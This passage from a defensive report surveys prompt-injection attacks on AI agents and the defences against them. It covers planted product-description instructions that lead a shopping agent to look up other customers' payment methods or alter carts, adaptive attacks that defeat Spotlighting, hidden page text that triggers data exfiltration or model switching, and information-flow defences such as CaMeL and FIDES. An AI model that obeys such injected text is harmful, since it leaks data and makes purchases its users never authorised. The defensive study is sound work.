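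In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) planted instructions in product descriptions read by a shopping agent. In one attack, the agent looked up another customer's payment methods in 90% of tests. In another, it built a cart that didn't match the listing, such as one with an extra item or a higher price, in 56% of tests. The altered carts still had valid signatures, and the lookup happened before there was a cart to sign. These rates are for the small Gemini model that AP2's sample agents use by default, and the researchers had first refined the wording of the planted instructions against undefended agents, so the rates don't predict how often a stronger model would fail.

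AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on limits in the mandates, such as a maximum amount or a list of approved sellers. Louck and colleagues found that one of the protocol's two sample agents, which handles purchases that a person confirms, leaves these limits empty.

The researchers' own defence, A-VIP, saves a copy of the listing when the agent displays it, then rejects any cart whose items, prices or total don't match. The wallet also identifies the account from the login session, so the agent can't choose whose payment methods to look up. These checks blocked both attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases. They only test whether the cart matches the listing and the lookup belongs to the session, so they don't need to detect malicious descriptions.

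### Marking outside text for the model

The simplest way to use provenance against hidden instructions is to tell the model which text came from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of doing this, each with an instruction not to obey the marked text:

- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after the outside text.
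- **Datamarking** replaces every space with a symbol, so Alder's page might read "delivery^in^six^weeks".
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can still read.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters cut the success rate of attacks by about half. In a summarising task, datamarking cut it from around 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at its ordinary tasks, although GPT-4 performed well with it. The test used 1,000 documents with variations on one simple attack, which told the model to reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew the delimiters could add more of them.

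Much harder tests came in October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, the benchmark's fixed attacks got past Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, and participants in a public competition found another 265 successful attacks. From their description, Nasr and colleagues seem to have tested the delimiter version, the weakest of the three, so the result is weaker evidence about encoding.

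*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of this defence that inserts a marker every eight characters, which roughly doubles the number of tokens in the outside text. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's key phrases. The model didn't learn a general rule about whose instructions to follow, which helps explain why this kind of defence fails against new attacks.

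Models have become more resistant, but persistent attackers still succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found no model fully robust. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget.

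Marking outside text is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and stops careless attacks. But the marks work only if the model follows them, so the pump buyer shouldn't treat them as a reason to give its agent more powers.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Information-flow control labels data by origin and uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to restrict what the labelled data may affect. *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that defences constraining an agent's actions don't have to recognise an attack but do need a clear specification of what the agent should be doing.

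Google DeepMind introduced one such system, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces CaMeL to two earlier ideas. One is a pair of separate models, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The other is capabilities, which in CaMeL are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it.

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to find Alder's price and delivery time and email them to the finance manager. A simplified version of CaMeL's process would be:

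1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no web pages. It writes a short program:

```
page  = fetch(alder_product_page)
terms = ask_isolated_model("Find the price and delivery time", page)
send_email(to=finance_manager, body=terms)
```

2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the page and tags it as coming from the web.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and extracts the terms. The result keeps the page's tag.
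4. Before sending the email, the software checks the tag on each argument. The company's policy requires a trusted recipient but allows web text in the body. The recipient came from the employee, so the email goes out.

The hidden sentence reaches only the second model, which can't send email or open the supplier files. The program has no step that reads those files, and the page can't add one because the planning model wrote the program before the page was fetched. The attacker could still make the second model report a false price.

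If the employee had instead asked the agent to write to the sales address on Alder's page, that address would have the web tag. The software would then block the email or ask the employee to approve it, even if the address was genuine.

Planning in advance also makes CaMeL rigid. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends it to groups of agents, explains that the planning model must be given the format of every tool's output in advance, so developers must add this to the tool descriptions. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences.

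*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes every branch of the plan before it receives any screen content.

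### FIDES: labels that follow the data

In Microsoft's FIDES, the planning model can choose each step after the last one finishes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter of each label:

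```
trusted + untrusted           = untrusted
{buyer, finance} + everyone   = {buyer, finance}
```

The planner's context, meaning everything the planning model has read so far, also has a label. If a tool returns data that would lower the context's label, the software hides the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For the same request about Alder's terms, the steps are:

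| Step | What the software does | Planner's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | Labels it trusted | Trusted |
| The planner fetches Alder's page | Labels it untrusted and hides it in `#page_0` | Trusted |
| The planner has an isolated model extract the terms | Hides the untrusted result in `#terms_0` | Trusted |
| The planner emails `#terms_0` to the finance manager | Allows the call, because the decision and the recipient are trusted | Trusted |

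The planner may instead open `#page_0` and read it. Its context and every later decision then become untrusted. If it follows the hidden sentence and tries to email the supplier prices, the software blocks the call. The reader label can block it too, because the outside address isn't on the list of people who may see those prices.

When a task depends on a page's content, FIDES can let the planner see a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether Alder delivers within eight weeks. A single yes or no can't contain a new instruction, so the company's policy might let the planner act on it, although the page can still make the answer wrong.

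Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the number of successful attacks, after they removed cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly, and the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setup | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
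| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, with or without the variables. Under those checks, the variables raised the share of tasks the agent completed by about 8 percentage points on average, and by 16 points with o1, a stronger model.

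The zeros have a narrow meaning because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the test perfectly. The zeros also exclude attacks that only changed the text of an answer, which could be the most damaging kind for a company choosing a supplier.

### Objections to enforced labels

Averaged over the four types of task, FIDES with policy checks completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison is unfair. In practice, people approve an ordinary agent's risky actions one by one, but the benchmark lets that agent act freely while giving the protected agent no way to ask for approval. When they counted approvals, even basic label checks cut them by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering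 the number of tasks completed.

PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES, gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It can also ask a person to endorse a document once instead of approving every action that follows from it, so an email listing ten jobs leads to one question instead of ten.

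However, Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed a person would grant them. An employee who endorsed Alder's page after viewing it in a browser would also endorse the white text. The approval screen therefore has to show everything the model would read.

Labels can also spread too far. If one untrusted sentence enters the context, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, including parts that sentence didn't affect. Labeling each field separately reduces the problem, because an email's date can then stay trusted when its body isn't. Costa and colleagues also describe a method that finds which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from only those messages. The new response can have a less restrictive label because the other messages weren't used to produce it.

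A more serious problem is that every decision depends on correct original labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems usually label whatever the user types as trusted, so text from Alder's page becomes trusted when an employee pastes it in. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

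Proofs of origin can help defend against hidden instructions. If a company's policy is to trust its own supplier files, a Merkle proof would stop a dishonest host from passing off a forged document as one of them. The company still has to decide which origins to trust.

Researchers have tested most of these systems only against fixed sets of attacks, the kind of test that once made Spotlighting look strong. Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe tried an attack adapted to Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack did no better, at 2.6%. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because they used one small model and one handwritten type of attack.

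Even a perfect check of tool calls would let some information leak. The label checks in FIDES don't cover what an observer could infer from the order of an agent's actions, and the CaMeL paper demonstrates similar leaks in CaMeL itself.

### When a page states a fact instead of an order

The third attack by Louck and colleagues used a false claim about the products instead of an instruction. For example, the merchant's text stated that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The agent recommended the expensive product in 73.3% of tests on a newer version of the default model, compared with 23.3% on the older one. The attack worked on all 17 Google models they tested, but succeeded only 1.2% of the time on a model from another company. That suggests developers can train models to resist it.

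Enforced labels can't solve this problem, because product pages are supposed to influence a purchasing agent's choice. The company could limit the agent to four approved suppliers, which would prevent orders to anyone else, but a page could still steer the agent towards Alder, one of the four.

A-VIP doesn't block this attack either, since the cart matches the listing. It prompts the customer to confirm before the agent buys the more expensive of two suitable products, but only if the customer hasn't set a budget. If they have, the attack could succeed unnoticed as long as the price stays within it. The pump buyer should therefore check any claim that decides a purchase, such as a rival's pump being out of production, with someone other than the seller who benefits from it.

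Limiting the agent's powers reduces the damage from both kinds of attack. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* recommends Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, access sensitive data, and make changes or communicate externally. The purchasing agent does all three. The company could split it into one agent that reads the web but can't see supplier prices or place orders, and another that handles prices and orders but never reads web pages. An employee would pass the first agent's recommendation to the second.

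### Signing the employee's instructions

Besides labeling text the agent shouldn't obey, a company can sign the employee's instructions to mark them as ones the agent should obey. *A2AS* (2025) proposes placing each user message between tags that contain a hash of its text, origin and other details. Software checks the hash before the model reads the message and can reject the message if someone has altered it. Alder's page would have no valid tag, but the model would still read the page and could obey it.

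Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, add enforcement. Each signed instruction contains its text, a link to the instruction it came from, and a policy listing what it allows and denies. When the agent breaks a job into smaller steps, it writes and signs a new instruction for each one. The new policy can only become stricter:

```
allowed(new) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(company)
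denied(new)  = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(company)
```

The first line keeps only what all three policies allow, and the second denies anything that any of them denies. Suppose the employee's signed request to compare pumps allows web pages but denies access to current supplier prices. Text on Alder's page then leads the agent to write a new step that looks up those prices. The step inherits the denial, so the software refuses it regardless of how the agent justifies it.

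The agent signed the new step with its own key, so the signature wouldn't have exposed the attack. The protection comes entirely from the policy, which would have allowed the same step if the employee had permitted access to supplier prices so that the agent could compare them with Alder's. The design also passes the employee's original words along at every step so that a model can check whether the work still follows them, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

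Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in a test covering six categories, with no false alarms. The test again used representative attacks, and Rajagopalan's company makes the platform they built the system on.

### Tracing an incident to the text that caused it

If an attack gets through, the company will want to know which text caused it. Suppose the agent emailed the supplier prices after reading 200 passages from websites. The company can search for the cause with the context attribution methods described earlier, but testing every combination of passages would take far too long.

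Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, narrow the search in rounds. To find the five most influential passages:

1. Divide the 200 passages into ten groups of 20.
2. Estimate how much each group raises the probability of what the model wrote, in this case the call to the email tool.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and score the ten new groups.
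5. Repeat until each group contains one passage, which takes five or six rounds.

A passage may matter only in combination with another. If the hidden sentence refers to an address elsewhere on the page, it might have no effect without that address. An ordinary Shapley value averages over many combinations in which the address is missing, which hides the effect. TracLLM averages only the largest increases, for example the top 20%. In a test on questions from the NQ dataset, it found 89% of the malicious texts that the PoisonedRAG attack had planted.

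The agent's own citations are even less reliable after an attack. Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can include instructions that make the model cite the wrong text.

*AttnTrace* (2025), a method based on attention weights, was more accurate and efficient than earlier methods in its developers' tests. It can also help detect attacks in long documents by finding the passages that most influenced the output, then running an attack detector on only those passages.

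Tracing comes too late to stop the email, and it depends on the company having kept everything the agent read. A notarised copy of the page couldn't have prevented the attack, but the company can now use it to show that the sentence came from Alder's server. The company still wouldn't know who wrote the sentence, since a hacker or a customer posting a review could have added it.

### When a page changes which model answers

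Outside text can also affect which model answers, as when the security bulletin on the supplier's page made Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that files, search results, memory and connected services can also trigger a switch.

Kaplan showed in July 2026 that the material an agent reads can change which model answers. In *A PDF Picked My Model* (Kaplan, 2026), the coding tool Claude Code was set to use Fable, but an Opus model answered when the tool was asked to summarise a one-page handout on undergraduate biology. The same happened when the agent fetched the material from a web page. Kaplan argues that someone could trigger this switch deliberately to push a difficult job onto a weaker model or one that is easier to attack.

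Kaplan's company, Origin, sells software that monitors such switches, so it benefits if customers worry about them. The demonstration also gives no rate and didn't test whether a switch makes a real attack more likely to succeed. But the basic finding is credible because it matches Anthropic's documentation.

Anthropic updated its biology classifier on 6 August, so the same handout might not trigger a switch today. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, a more capable fallback than Opus 4.8. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. After a switch, conversations in Anthropic's apps stay on the Opus model unless the user switches back.

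The purchasing agent's records would show the switch. If the company turns fallback off, a flagged request stops the work instead. This protects the quality of the answer but lets a hostile page halt the agent.

Separating the planner from outside text should limit the damage. In CaMeL, the page reaches only the isolated model. The same is true in FIDES while the page stays hidden in a variable. If the two models run as separate requests, a flagged page could change the model that extracts Alder's delivery time, but not the one that plans the next step.

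### Five attacks and the checks that catch them

The table shows how this report's main checks perform against five attacks on the purchasing agent. In the first, a relay alters the model's response. In the second, the host invents a supplier's page. In the third, Alder's genuine page contains the hidden sentence. In the fourth, a page triggers a switch to another model. In the fifth, someone has planted false praise of Alder in the model's training data. "Detects" means the check would reveal the attack to someone who looked at the result, and "prevents" means it could stop the agent from acting.

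| Check | Altered response | Forged page | Genuine page with hidden instructions | Triggered model switch | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's record of the model | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects, if no relay has edited the record | Misses |
| Testing the model from outside | Detects frequent changes only | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Proof of the computation, or attested hardware that signs answers | Detects | Misses | Misses | Detects | Misses |
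| Provider's signature on the response | Prevents, for the parts it covers | Misses | Misses | Detects, if it covers the model's name | Misses |
| Proof of a page's origin | Misses | Prevents, if the agent accepts only proven pages | Misses, but identifies the website | Misses, but identifies the website | Misses |
| Labels enforced outside the model | Misses | Prevents forbidden actions, if the page is labelled untrusted | Prevents forbidden actions, but misses false claims | Prevents a switch of the planner, if the page stays hidden from it | Misses |
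| Context attribution | Misses | Misses the forgery, but can show the page's influence | Detects afterwards | Misses | Gives a hint, if removing every page changes nothing |
| Search of committed training data | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | May detect, if the list of data is complete |
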